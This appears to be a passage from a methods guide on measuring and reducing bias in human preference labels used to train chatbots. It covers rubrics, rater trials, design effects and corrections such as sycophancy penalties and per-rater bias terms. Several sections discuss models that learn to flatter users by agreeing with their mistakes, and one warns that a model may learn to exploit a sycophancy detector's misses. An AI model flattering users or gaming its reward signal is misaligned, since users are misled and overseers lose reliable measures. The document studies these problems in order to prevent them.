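A rater's overall impression of an answer can influence their scores for its separate qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. Ito and Kashima tested whether scoring one criterion at a time reduces this effect among crowdworkers. The workers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In each task, they saw either all five criteria or only one.

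When workers scored the criteria separately, their five scores for a text differed more from one another. The average variance across criteria was 0.54 for reviews, compared with 0.34 when workers scored the criteria together. For profiles, the figures were 0.56 and 0.40. Average scores hardly changed.

Separate scoring could have caused this by weakening the halo effect, but random error could produce the same pattern. The single-criterion tasks ran on different days, and a person's standards may drift from one day to the next. If that drift added an independent error to each score with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, it would account for the whole difference in the reviews. Scoring all the criteria together also made workers more cautious in general, which isn't a halo effect. They used the extreme scores less often, and their ratings varied less from text to text.

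Ito and Kashima did not randomly assign workers to the two arrangements. About a quarter of the people who rated reviews, and 44% of those who rated profiles, took part in both, and the paper is inconsistent about which arrangement came first. Ito and Kashima also had no independent correct scores for comparison, so the experiment can't show that separate scores were more accurate. Separate scoring cost twice as much, at two cents per criterion or ten cents for all five, compared with five cents when a worker scored everything together.

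Separating the criteria helps only if raters can judge each one. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment judged each kind of error separately but still missed most of the factual errors in assertive outputs. If raters can't judge a criterion, such as the accuracy of a medical claim, the programme needs to find better-informed raters or give its current ones sources to consult.

### Detailed rubrics

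A rubric defines each score and usually gives worked examples. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) wrote one for a specific fault in chatbot advice, reassuring users instead of helping them. Suppose a user has just lost their job, has two months of savings, and asks what to do first. An answer that says to take time and lean on friends but never mentions unemployment benefits would score badly.

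In what the researchers call a deletion test, raters mentally remove every purely supportive sentence and ask whether the rest is still a complete reply. They score this fault 0 or 1 if it is, 2 if the rest is noticeably thin, and 3 if almost nothing remains. Like the instruction to consider the opposite, this test gives raters a definite step to carry out instead of a warning to ignore warmth.

Ariel and Laban used the rubric to score 4,134 answers from 18 models. Two outside raters, recruited online, then scored 191 of the same answers. On this fault, the outside raters' average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.82 with the researchers' scores, and the outside raters had a kappa of 0.79 with each other. The researchers put more weight on these figures than on their own agreement, because two people who develop a rubric together will agree "almost by construction".

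A kappa of 0.82 is good evidence that strangers can learn to apply the rubric, but it doesn't show that the rubric reduces bias, because no group scored the same answers under simpler instructions. The rubric added almost nothing if raters with a one-line definition would have reached 0.80, and a great deal if they would have reached only 0.50.

Instructions could make raters agree much more without reducing their bias. Suppose a rubric wrongly classed "call your sister tonight" as pure comfort, although it may be the most useful advice in the answer for someone in distress. Researchers and outside raters who followed the rubric would all delete the sentence and give the answer the same low score.

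A programme could check whether the deletion test reduces a bias towards warmth by writing matched pairs of answers, with and without reassuring sentences. Two groups of raters would score the answers' practical value, one group with the rubric and one without. If the gap in scores between the versions is smaller in the group with the rubric, the rubric has reduced the bias.

The deletion test also misses other faults. Without its praise, the agreeing answer in the flu pair still gives a complete five-day schedule, so it passes even though the pills are useless. In one set of human-scored answers, Ariel and Laban found that 35.0% were sycophantic but only 7.5% had replaced help with reassurance. A programme to reduce sycophancy needs to ask raters separately whether the answer is true.

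### Training raters to judge as the algorithm assumes

A learning algorithm relies on an assumption about how people's choices reflect what they value. If raters' choices don't fit that assumption, the algorithm will learn the wrong values even from careful labels. Developers usually respond by looking for a more realistic assumption. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make raters' choices fit the existing assumption.

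The participants compared routes in a simple game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. People might judge a short stretch of driving by its partial return (the number of points collected along it) or by its regret (how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available).

These rules can favour different routes. Suppose the goal is five moves away. One driver spends three moves going the wrong way and collects two coins, scoring −1. Another drives three moves straight towards the goal and scores −3. The first driver has the better partial return, but is now eight moves from the goal and, if there are no more coins on the way, can finish with at most 41 points. The second can finish with 45, so the detour has a regret of 4 and the direct route a regret of 0. Using the same logistic function as the Bradley-Terry model,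 an algorithm that assumes people judge by partial return would predict that 88% of them choose the coins, and one that assumes they judge by regret would predict that 98% choose the direct route.

The researchers taught every participant how the game scored points, then ran three experiments, each with a control group. In one, they displayed the partial return or regret of each route beside it, without telling people to use it. About 40 people in each group judged 35 to 50 pairs. The choices of people who saw a measure fitted it significantly better than the control group's choices. This shows that people are easy to influence, but a real programme could not use this method because it would have to know the correct scores already.

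The second experiment is closer to what a programme could do. The researchers taught people to calculate either regret or partial return and let them practise with feedback. Ten people in each group then judged the same 50 pairs. Both kinds of training brought people's choices significantly closer to the measure they had learned. But following the instructions more closely did not always produce a better model. Training in regret produced near-optimal driving more often than the control group's labels did, while training in partial return led to comparatively poor results.

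The researchers also checked whether the training carried over to a different game, with a spaceship and new scoring. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not, and the choices of people trained in regret fitted the regret rule slightly worse than the control group's. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and people trained in it reported more difficulty concentrating and following the rule.

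In the last experiment, the researchers changed only the question, which for the control group was "Which path do you prefer?" New wording moved choices towards the intended rule, but the effect was significant only for some rules in some versions of the game. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying, but it is less dependable than training.

These experiments aimed to make people follow a rule, whether or not it was a good one, so they did not measure bias in the sense used here. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that most language model training relies on judgments of single responses, where the differences between these rules largely disappear. The warning about transfer still applies. A programme that trains its raters on medical questions should not assume that they will apply the lesson to legal ones, especially if the lesson is demanding.

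### When a correction goes too far

Raters who are warned about a bias learn which way to adjust but not how far, so they may overcorrect. No published experiment appears to have measured overcorrection in AI preference labels, but it could plausibly happen without the people running a programme noticing.

Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 56% of the time, and a new instruction warns them about flattery. They start to mark down answers that open with "You're right", and choose those only 44% of the time. They don't notice subtler agreement, and still choose those answers 56% of the time. If half the pairs are of each kind, the overall figure is 50%, so the raters look unbiased even though they are biased on both kinds. The programme would find this only by reporting results separately for obvious and subtle agreement.

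Removing a bias can also lower accuracy, even without overcorrection. In the earlier stance-reversal example, raters chose the correct answer 76% of the time when the user agreed with it and 64% of the time when the user did not. If users are right in 80% of ordinary conversations, the raters' overall accuracy is 73.6%. Instructions that made them ignore the user's view completely would bring accuracy to 70% in both cases. Overall accuracy would then fall to 70%, because the raters would lose a useful clue to the correct answer.

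The programme may still want those instructions, because accuracy rises from 64% to 70% when the user is wrong, and a model learns from those cases not to be sycophantic. But if raters overcorrected by the same amount as their original bias, their overall accuracy would be only 66.4%. The programme should therefore report accuracy separately for users who are right and users who are wrong.

Biases can also offset each other. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues analysed 200 American crowdworkers' truthfulness ratings of 180 political statements that professional fact-checkers had already judged. On a scale from −1 (false) to 1 (true), the workers rated statements 0.32 too high on average. They also had a slight tendency, mainly among Republicans, to overrate statements that confirmed their own politics. As a result, the average worker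 judged other parties' statements more accurately than their own party's. The analysis was exploratory, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

Correcting one bias at a time is risky, even when the instructions work as intended. Suppose a worker rates every statement 0.3 too high, and partisanship adds another 0.1 for their own side and subtracts 0.1 for the other. The errors are then 0.4 for their own side and 0.2 for the other. Instructions that remove only the partisanship leave an error of 0.3 on both sides, so ratings of the other side become less accurate. Instructions that remove only the general overrating leave errors of 0.1 and −0.1, so the worker now underrates the other side's statements.

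Training people to avoid typical rating errors can do similar damage. If raters learn that giving the same score on every criterion is a sign of the halo effect, they may spread out their scores whether or not the answer deserves it. An answer that merits a 4 on all five criteria might receive 5, 4, 3, 4 and 4. The scores now show less apparent halo effect, but two of them are wrong. In 1980, Bernardin and Pence reported that performance appraisal raters trained against halo and leniency errors made fewer of them but rated less accurately. For the same reason, the wider spread of scores in Ito and Kashima's experiment isn't enough to show an improvement.

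### Biases that instructions create

Raters can learn the wrong lesson from the examples in their instructions. If all the bad answers in a guide are long and friendly, and all the good ones are short and blunt, raters may learn to prefer short, blunt answers. If the people who wrote the guide also wrote the qualifying test, its items would probably have the same pattern, and these raters could score perfectly on it.

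The remedy is to choose examples in which the feature and the verdict vary independently. A guide on sycophancy would need at least four: an answer that rightly agrees with the user, one that wrongly agrees, one that rightly corrects the user, and one that wrongly corrects them. Ariel and Laban did something similar in their benchmark. In 35 of its 230 scenarios, the user wants only comfort, and the fault is unsolicited problem-solving. Raters who had learned to penalise warmth would get those scenarios wrong.

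Raters also use examples as a reference point. If every example of a harmful reply describes how to build a bomb, a reply that gives a schedule for taking leftover antibiotics may seem too mild to count. Borderline examples, with an explanation of why each one does or doesn't count, are more useful to raters than extreme ones.

Even telling raters what their labels are for can change the labels they give. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people adjusted their judgements when they believed their responses would shape a learning system, and sometimes overrode their own views to instil the behaviour they wanted. Raters who know their labels will train a chatbot might choose the answer they think a chatbot should learn from instead of the better answer to this user. The developer may want this, but should specify in the instructions which of the two to judge.

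### A checklist for the people who design the task

Task designers can spot many of these problems before any rater sees the instructions. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, by Draws, Rieger and colleagues, is meant for these designers rather than for raters. It adapts 12 questions that Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony wrote for business decisions. This table applies nine of the checklist's items to preference labels.

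| Possible bias | What to ask about the task |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | Does the pay reward speed or one kind of verdict? |
| Liking | Could raters choose an answer because they like its tone? |
| Bandwagon effect | Can raters see how others voted? |
| Salience | Do lists or bold type make one answer stand out? |
| Confirmation bias | Do raters already have a view on the question? |
| Availability | Does the conversation call up a stereotype? |
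| Anchoring | Do the examples or first few items set a reference point? |
| Halo effect | Could an irrelevant quality affect the verdict? |
| Overconfidence | Could raters overestimate how well they can judge the claim? |

The other three items mostly affect who takes the task and how well they finish it. Workers may lose interest in a task that takes longer than they expected, accept one without realising they lack the expertise, or avoid one if they doubt they will be paid fairly.

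Draws, Rieger and colleagues recommend going through the list before collecting data, while the design is still easy to change. A programme that finds a possible bias can measure it, change the task to reduce it, or record it as a limitation for later users of the labels. It could measure the effect of liking, for example, by asking raters how much they like each answer and checking whether that predicts their verdicts. The researchers applied the list to studies from three years of a crowdsourcing conference and found that these biases could have affected the vast majority, but that few studies had assessed or reported them.

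They did not test whether tasks designed with the checklist produce less biased labels, and they knew of no standard tests for the individual biases. Almost any rating task will raise several of the 12 concerns, so the programme can't use the list to tell which of them matter. For preference labels, it can start with the biases that would do the most harm in a trained model, and use stance reversal, matched pairs or gold items to check whether its raters have them.

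## Running the trial and reading the result

A programme has to run its own trial to find out how much bias new instructions remove from its labels. In the simplest design, half the raters get the current instructions, half get the new ones, and all of them judge the same test pairs.

### Setting up the trial

Before collecting any labels, the programme writes down how it will measure bias, how much it will tolerate and how many raters it will use. Otherwise, someone could measure six biases and report only the one that fell. In the worked example below, the measure is how often raters choose the answer that agrees with the user in a stance-reversal test, and the tolerated range is 45% to 55%.

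A computer should then assign each rater to a group at random. If raters volunteer for the new instructions, the trial compares two kinds of people as well as two sets of instructions. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) had this difficulty in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They offered business students a video game that trains people to resist confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and compared students who played it before a class exercise with students who had not yet played. The students chose their own training sessions, and the trained group scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. Training might have raised those scores, or more reflective students might have signed up for earlier sessions. The effect of training remained when the researchers adjusted for the scores, but they could not adjust for differences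 they had not measured.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) provide a better model in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task that involved judging whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions, and each of the 3,000 tweets received three labels under every version. They also checked that the five groups were demographically similar.

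The versions differed only in how they arranged the questions. Raters found hate speech in 26.8% of tweets when the questions about hate speech and offensive language shared a screen, and in 33.5% when they checked all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language. A trial of instructions therefore has to keep the screens and the order of questions the same in both groups, or a change in layout could look like an effect of the wording. The researchers could not say which layout produced the most accurate judgements because they had no correct labels to compare against.

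Randomly assigning individual raters works badly if they sit together and discuss the task. The programme can assign whole teams instead, but it then needs many of them. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for the standard statistical correction. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. Giving the new instructions to one contracting company and the old ones to another is worse, because any difference between the companies' staff would look like an effect of the instructions.

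Raters should not know which items are tests. Sellier and colleagues measured bias through an exercise that other teachers set in an ordinary class, without mentioning the training game. Students decided whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure, and a careful reading of the data showed that it should withdraw. Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained ones, a relative fall of 19%, although one version of the article's abstract gives 29%.

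A rating programme can get similar secrecy by mixing test pairs into ordinary work, perhaps one in ten items. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) describes this as fairly common for gold items, and recommends reporting how the researchers chose the items, how often they appeared and what score led to a rater's removal. The other precautions are routine. In *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generators, the researchers hid the models' names, shuffled which output appeared on which side, randomised the order of comparisons and let raters take breaks. The programme can tell raters beforehand that some items are tests without saying which, and explain the purpose afterwards.

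The trial should also record accuracy, time and a few biases that the new instructions do not mention, such as preferences for long or confident answers. If every test pair has a known correct answer, the same labels measure both bias and accuracy. Time matters because an extra 15 seconds per judgement adds about 417 hours to a project with 100,000 labels. Both groups need practice before the timing starts. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), crowdworkers became 25% faster at a checking task with experience, so new instructions will seem slow at first just because they are unfamiliar.

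Raters who quit can bias the comparison. Suppose the new instructions are tedious and 50 of 200 raters give up before reaching the test pairs. If those 50 would have chosen the agreeing answer 60% of the time and the remaining 150 choose it 52% of the time, the programme will report 52% when the figure for the whole group is 54%. It should therefore report how many people left each group. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, analyse the doubly robust estimator, a statistical method for correcting this problem. It combines a model of which labels are missing with a model of what they would have been, and works if either model is right. It can't correct for unrecorded differences between the raters who left and those who stayed.

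### Why ten labels from one rater count for less than ten

A rater who likes agreeable answers will tend to choose them repeatedly, so the tenth label from that person partly repeats what the first nine showed. The within-rater correlation measures how alike one rater's labels are. It is 0 if they resemble each other no more than labels from different people, and 1 if each rater always makes the same kind of choice. The design effect turns this correlation into a correction for the size of the sample:

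design effect = 1 + (labels per rater − 1) × within-rater correlation

Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative. With ten labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so 2,000 labels are as informative as about 1,380 independent ones.

Even a correlation of 0.05 implies real differences between raters. If raters choose the agreeing answer 54% of the time on average, their individual rates would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so roughly a third of raters would fall below 43% or above 65%.

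Nobody appears to have published this correlation for people who label AI responses. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for trials that assign whole classes or hospitals, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20. Those figures describe students within a group, not labels from the same rater, so they are only a starting point for planning. A small pilot would give a better estimate.

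Once the labels are in, the analyst can avoid the formula altogether. When everyone judges ten pairs, it is enough to calculate each rater's own share of agreeing choices and treat the 200 shares as 200 observations. If raters supply different numbers of labels, the analyst can use the clustered standard error described in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024):

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (label i − mean) × (label j − mean)

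The sum covers every ordered pair of different labels from the same rater, and n is the total number of labels. If a rater's labels tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The paper applies the formula to test questions that come in groups, and here each rater's labels form a group.

The design effect also shows why recruiting more raters is better than asking the same raters for more labels. If 400 raters judge ten pairs each, their 4,000 labels are worth about 2,760 independent ones. If 200 raters judge 20 pairs each, the design effect rises to 1.95 and the 4,000 labels are worth only about 2,050. However many pairs those 200 raters judge, their labels cannot be worth more than 200 / 0.05 = 4,000 independent labels.

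Red-team ratings need the same correction. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful replies to 299 independent prompts. By the same arithmetic, raters who catch all of 299 harmful gold transcripts have probably shown that they miss fewer than 1%. But if each rater judged ten of the transcripts and the within-rater correlation was 0.10, the programme would need about 570 transcripts to support that conclusion.

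The test pairs are also a sample, so the choice of pairs adds error that extra raters will not reduce. If the bias varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 5 points, using 20 pairs adds a standard error of 1.1 points to each group's result, and using 100 pairs adds half a point. This error matters less for the difference between the groups, because both judge the same pairs.

### A worked trial

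Suppose a programme assigns 200 raters to each set of instructions, and each rater judges ten test pairs. Suppose also that there are enough pairs to ignore the variation between them, and that the within-rater correlation is 0.05.

| | Current instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Equivalent independent labels | 1,380 | 1,380 |
| Agreeing answer chosen | 58% | 54% |
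| 95% interval | 55.4% to 60.6% | 51.4% to 56.6% |
| Correct answer chosen | 70% | 69% |

The new instructions reduce the share of agreeing choices by 4 points. The standard error of this difference is:

√(1.45 × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 2,000) = 0.0189, or 1.9 points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.7 points, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.3 to 7.7 points. The new instructions are probably better than the current ones, though the improvement could be tiny.

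This conclusion depends on the correlation. If the analyst wrongly treated all the labels as independent, the interval would run from 0.9 to 7.1 points and the result would look more secure than it is. If the correlation were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the interval would run from −0.2 to 8.2, and the trial would not have shown an improvement.

The trial has shown that the new instructions are better than the baseline, but not that they are acceptable. Equivalence testing requires their whole interval to lie within the tolerance, 45% to 55%, and it reaches 56.6%. The current instructions do worse, because their whole interval lies above 55%.

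Improving the instructions is likely to be cheaper than collecting enough labels to show that a figure this close to the limit is below it. If the true figure is 54%, the programme needs about 28,000 labels from 2,800 raters to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 55%. Asking the original 200 raters to judge more pairs would not be enough, because even an unlimited number of labels from them would leave a margin of error of 1.5 points. If a further revision of the instructions brought the true figure down to 52%, about 320 raters would be enough.

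### Accuracy, and what to do with the result

Raters who chose at random would split evenly and pass any test of bias, so the programme also needs a limit on lost accuracy. Suppose the limit is 5 points. In the worked trial, accuracy fell by 1 point, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 2.4. The new instructions pass because the largest loss in the interval is within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, the result would have been inconclusive.

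For this comparison, the user should be right in half the test pairs and wrong in the other half. Raters who rely less on the user lose accuracy when the user is right and gain it when the user is wrong. With an even split, these effects cancel, so any overall fall in accuracy means raters have become worse at judging the answers. If users were right in 80% of the pairs, accuracy would fall by 2.4 points just because the bias had shrunk.

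The table applies only if the new instructions have met the accuracy limit. If they have not, the programme should keep the current ones until it has fixed the problem.

| Shown to be less biased than the current instructions? | Shown to be within the tolerance? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Adopt the new instructions and use the labels for the stated purpose. |
| Yes | No | Adopt the new instructions, but do not yet rely on the labels for that purpose. |
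| No | Yes | Adopt the new instructions if the current ones are outside the tolerance or unproven. If both are within it, choose the more accurate or the cheaper. |
| No | No | Keep the current instructions, but do not rely on labels from either set. Rewrite the instructions or find better-informed judges. |

The worked trial falls in the second row. "No" in the tolerance column can mean that the interval crosses the limit, in which case more raters can settle whether the bias is within it. It can also mean that the interval lies entirely outside the limit, in which case the bias is too large and more labels will only confirm that.

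The programme should not keep adding raters and checking the interval until it fits, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. It is safer to fix the size of a second trial in advance and judge the instructions on that trial's results.

### How a trial can mislead

Raters may guess what the trial is for and try to produce the expected result, which psychologists call a demand effect. Evidence on the size of these effects is mixed. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 52 studies that varied what participants knew about the hypothesis. Cues about the hypothesis moved responses towards it by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the effects varied widely. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling them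 the hypothesis did not change their answers on average.

That null result offers a rating programme only limited reassurance. According to *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post about the study, telling people the hypothesis in most cases raised the share who could identify it by less than 10 percentage points. Participants who didn't take in the hint couldn't act on it, whereas raters who must pass a test on their instructions will read them much more carefully.

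Even a modest demand effect could account for the gain in the worked trial. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) hinted at the desired result in 11 standard tasks to measure how far this could shift the answers. Their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they considered modest. The standard deviation is about 0.5 for a nearly even choice between two answers, so 0.13 standard deviations is about 6.5 percentage points, more than the 4 points gained with the new instructions. The effect in an ordinary trial is probably smaller because raters aren't given a deliberate hint. A general wish to please would also affect both groups and largely cancel out.

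Instructions against sycophancy have to tell raters what the programme wants. The trial's result will be misleading if raters follow this advice only when they suspect a test, rather than in all their work. To check for this, the programme can include some obvious test pairs as well as hidden ones. If raters under the new instructions are much less biased on the obvious pairs than on the hidden ones, only the result from the hidden pairs should count. The programme could also use de Quidt and colleagues' method and give a third group the current instructions plus a sentence saying that the researchers expect raters to choose agreeing responses less often. If the added sentence hardly changes that group's choices, a wish to please is unlikely to explain the gain from the new instructions.

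New instructions can also reduce the bias they target while another bias grows. Suppose raters under the new instructions reward agreement less but rely more on a confident tone. They choose the agreeing answer 54% of the time, down from 58%, but choose the more confident of two equally good answers 59% of the time, up from 55%. In log-odds, the preference for agreement falls by 0.16 and the preference for confidence rises by 0.16. If the two biases add, a confident answer that agrees with the user's mistake has the same advantage over a hesitant correction as before.

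The trial therefore has to measure biases that the instructions do not mention. Length is a reasonable candidate. So is complex language, because Hosking and colleagues suspected that it can make a writer seem knowledgeable, as assertive language can. The list should be short, because if the programme tests ten biases that have not changed, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have changed significantly. An unexpected result on one of these measures calls for a follow-up test, unless it breaks a limit that the programme set in advance.

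Instructions that fail the trial on harder test pairs can pass on easy ones, because easy pairs hide most of a bias. In the worked trial, about 70% of raters would choose the correct answer on its merits. If 95% would, the same biases in log-odds would lead raters to choose the agreeing answer only about 52% of the time under the current instructions and 51% under the new ones. Both sets of instructions would then be within the tolerance, even though the current ones clearly failed on the harder pairs.

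Programmes can easily make this mistake because they already have simple items for catching careless raters. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, a false item paired the description "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a way to select preference questions whose answers are highly certain. Spiliopoulou and colleagues made attention checks by altering answers so that they deserved low scores on particular qualities. Such items catch raters who click without reading, but they don't reveal bias on close calls. The programme should draw its test pairs from ordinary work and check that raters take about as long over them, and disagree about as often, as they do with other ordinary pairs.

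### When to repeat the trial

The result applies to the raters and kinds of answer tested, so the programme should repeat the trial when either changes. The most predictable reason to repeat it is a new model. Training favours errors that raters miss, so the next model's answers may agree with users in ways the instructions do not cover. A new contractor, a new subject area or a substantial policy change is also a good reason.

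Raters may forget instructions against bias through the passage of time alone, but there is little evidence on how long people remember them. Sellier and colleagues reported that the effect of their training was no weaker among the 57 students who took the exercise 43 to 52 days later. Of those students, 63.2% made the inferior choice, compared with 56.8% of the students tested within 11 days and 72.2% of the untrained. But with only 57 people, the 95% interval for their improvement over the untrained group runs from about −6 to 24 percentage points, so the effect could have lasted or disappeared.

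Fatigue can affect raters' judgements within a single session. Kern and colleagues suspected this when the models they tested for detecting offensive language matched raters' labels less well if the raters had judged offensive language in their second pass through the tweets rather than their first. A trial of ten judgements on a quiet morning may therefore show less bias than the same raters have at the end of a normal shift.

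Between full trials, the programme can keep a few hidden test pairs in the ordinary work. If 200 raters each judge five a week, a month's 4,000 labels give a margin of about 2 points, enough to notice if the share of agreeing choices climbed back from 54% to 58%. The programme needs a steady supply of new pairs, because raters may recognise old ones or share the answers. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* used 11,290 different checks to stop people memorising them.

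It also helps to leave a small group of raters on the old instructions. If bias rises in both groups when a new model arrives, the new answers are probably the cause. If it rises only among raters with the new instructions, those instructions may be losing their effect.

### Whether working conditions shift judgements

Raters' tendencies may depend on how they are treated at work, although most trials assume those tendencies are fixed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained stress or distress leads raters to prefer responses that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate the user unconditionally, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical help. Some raters also do content moderation, which exposes them to violent or abusive material, and preference labelling itself can include conversations about suicide or abuse.

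If this happens, the errors would not cancel, because raters at the same company share schedules, policies and material. The researchers calculate the rise in the overall share of validating choices as f × δ, where f is the fraction of labels that come from raters in this state and δ is how much the state raises their chance of choosing the validating response. If 20% of labels are affected and the shift is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% in favor of the validating response.

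Correlation between raters does not change that shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. In the researchers' example, 1,000 raters give one label each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 labels measure the shift about as precisely as 48 independent labels would. These values are illustrative, not estimated from real raters.

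The framework makes five predictions:

- Raters who have had more exposure to distressing content will have a stronger preference for unconditional validation.
- The pattern in models' answers will be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions will differ most on emotionally charged prompts.
- On prompts from distressed users, affected models will offer more validation relative to practical redirection.
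- On borderline safety prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models will lean towards supportive engagement instead of standard refusals.

Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The rest concern models' outputs, which outsiders can examine. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts (50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases) and collects at least five answers per prompt from each model.

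The researchers set thresholds in advance. Automated classifications must agree with reference labels at a kappa above 0.6, and continuous measures must reach a reliability above 0.7. The researchers then test whether the gap between answers to distressed and neutral prompts differs between models by more than 0.3 standard deviations, and whether that difference remains significant after correction for multiple tests. Setting the threshold beforehand is good practice, but they did not derive 0.3 from any harm to users, so it is not a tolerance in the sense used here.

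The framework is a proposal with no reported results. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of one public model, Tulu 3 8B, to check whether the measures work. The proposal acknowledges that even a clear positive result would not show that raters' distress was responsible, because a developer might have made a model warm on purpose. The hypothesis is plausible, but there is no direct evidence yet that it holds for preference raters.

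If both groups of raters work under the same strain, random assignment keeps the comparison between instructions fair, but each group's choices may be further from 50% than rested raters' would be. The programme should therefore run the trial under normal working conditions, especially when checking the tolerance. A programme that already handles distressing prompts could also test whether strain has this effect, without adding to anyone's distress, by randomly giving some raters shorter blocks of those prompts and more breaks, then comparing the two groups' choices on the same hidden test pairs.

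## Correcting the bias that remains

A developer can sometimes use labels whose bias exceeds the tolerance, if it removes the excess during training. To do that, it has to know which feature of the responses raters overvalue or undervalue, and be able to detect that feature in new responses. It also has to decide how common the feature should be, because biased labels can't be used to determine that. Some methods also use a record of which rater gave which label, so a programme should keep one.

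### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

The most direct correction is to lower the reward model's score for answers with the unwanted feature. Shapira and colleagues, who developed the theory of how training amplifies sycophancy, also derived the smallest penalty that prevents the increase. When the user's belief is false, the developer subtracts λ from the score of every answer that agrees:

λ = max(0, ln(average e^(βr) of agreeing answers / average e^(βr) of correcting answers) / β)

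Here r is an answer's score, β is the optimisation pressure, and the averages are over the starting model's answers. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction by 0.20, the penalty is 0.20 at any pressure, and a model that agreed with mistaken users 30% of the time before training will still agree with them 30% of the time afterwards.

If scores vary more, the penalty depends on the pressure. In the earlier example where 5% of agreeing answers were charming and scored 3, no penalty is needed at a pressure of 1, because training already reduces agreement. At a pressure of 2, the penalty is 0.53. A developer who changes the pressure therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

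The penalty is the smallest in that it changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible while keeping the model no more sycophantic than it was at the start. A developer who wants less sycophancy than that needs a larger penalty. Calculating λ for each prompt takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single value for all prompts on which the user is wrong. This value keeps average agreement at its starting level, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

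Detecting which answers to penalise is the harder problem. The developer has to recognise both that an answer agrees with the user and that the user is wrong. Otherwise the penalty will also apply to correct answers, such as one agreeing with a user who says that antibiotics don't work against flu. A language model or a small classifier could make this judgement, but Shapira and colleagues warn that the model being trained may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

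Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, the gap is 0.20, the pressure is 10, and the detector misses one agreeing answer in five. Without a penalty, agreement would rise to 76%. With a penalty of 0.20 on the answers the detector catches, agreement would still rise to about 50%, because training would favour the agreeing answers that the detector misses. Measured by the detector, however, agreement would appear to fall from 24% to 17%. Even an enormous penalty would leave the model agreeing 39% of the time.

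Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. It is still an open question whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### Estimating a bias for each rater

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, try to keep the bias out of the reward in the first place. Their method extends DPO (training directly on the labels) by giving each rater k a bias θₖ towards a feature that the developer names:

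P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + θₖ(gA − gB))))

Here g is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 otherwise. A rater with a bias of 1 towards long answers will choose the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time. Training fits the biases and the language model together. When this rater chooses a long answer over a short one, the bias explains part of the choice, so the model learns less from it, and it learns more when the rater chooses the short one.

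The labels determine only the differences between the raters' biases. Suppose two raters have biases of 0.5 and 1.1 towards length. They would make the same choices if their biases were 0 and 0.6 and long answers deserved a reward 0.5 higher. The labels can't show whether long answers are better or all the raters overrate them, so the developer has to decide. By default, the method keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model. A developer can instead set a target, and Ferrara and colleagues suggest that judgements from a few raters known to be unbiased could also set the level.

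To test the method on biases of known size, the researchers signed the responses in a public dataset with first names associated with a gender and a race. They simulated 60 raters whose average bias towards each kind of name was about 1. The smaller of their two main models signed with a woman's name half the time before training, 96% of the time after ordinary DPO, and about 55% of the time after DPO with the bias terms. Across both models and both kinds of name, the method removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

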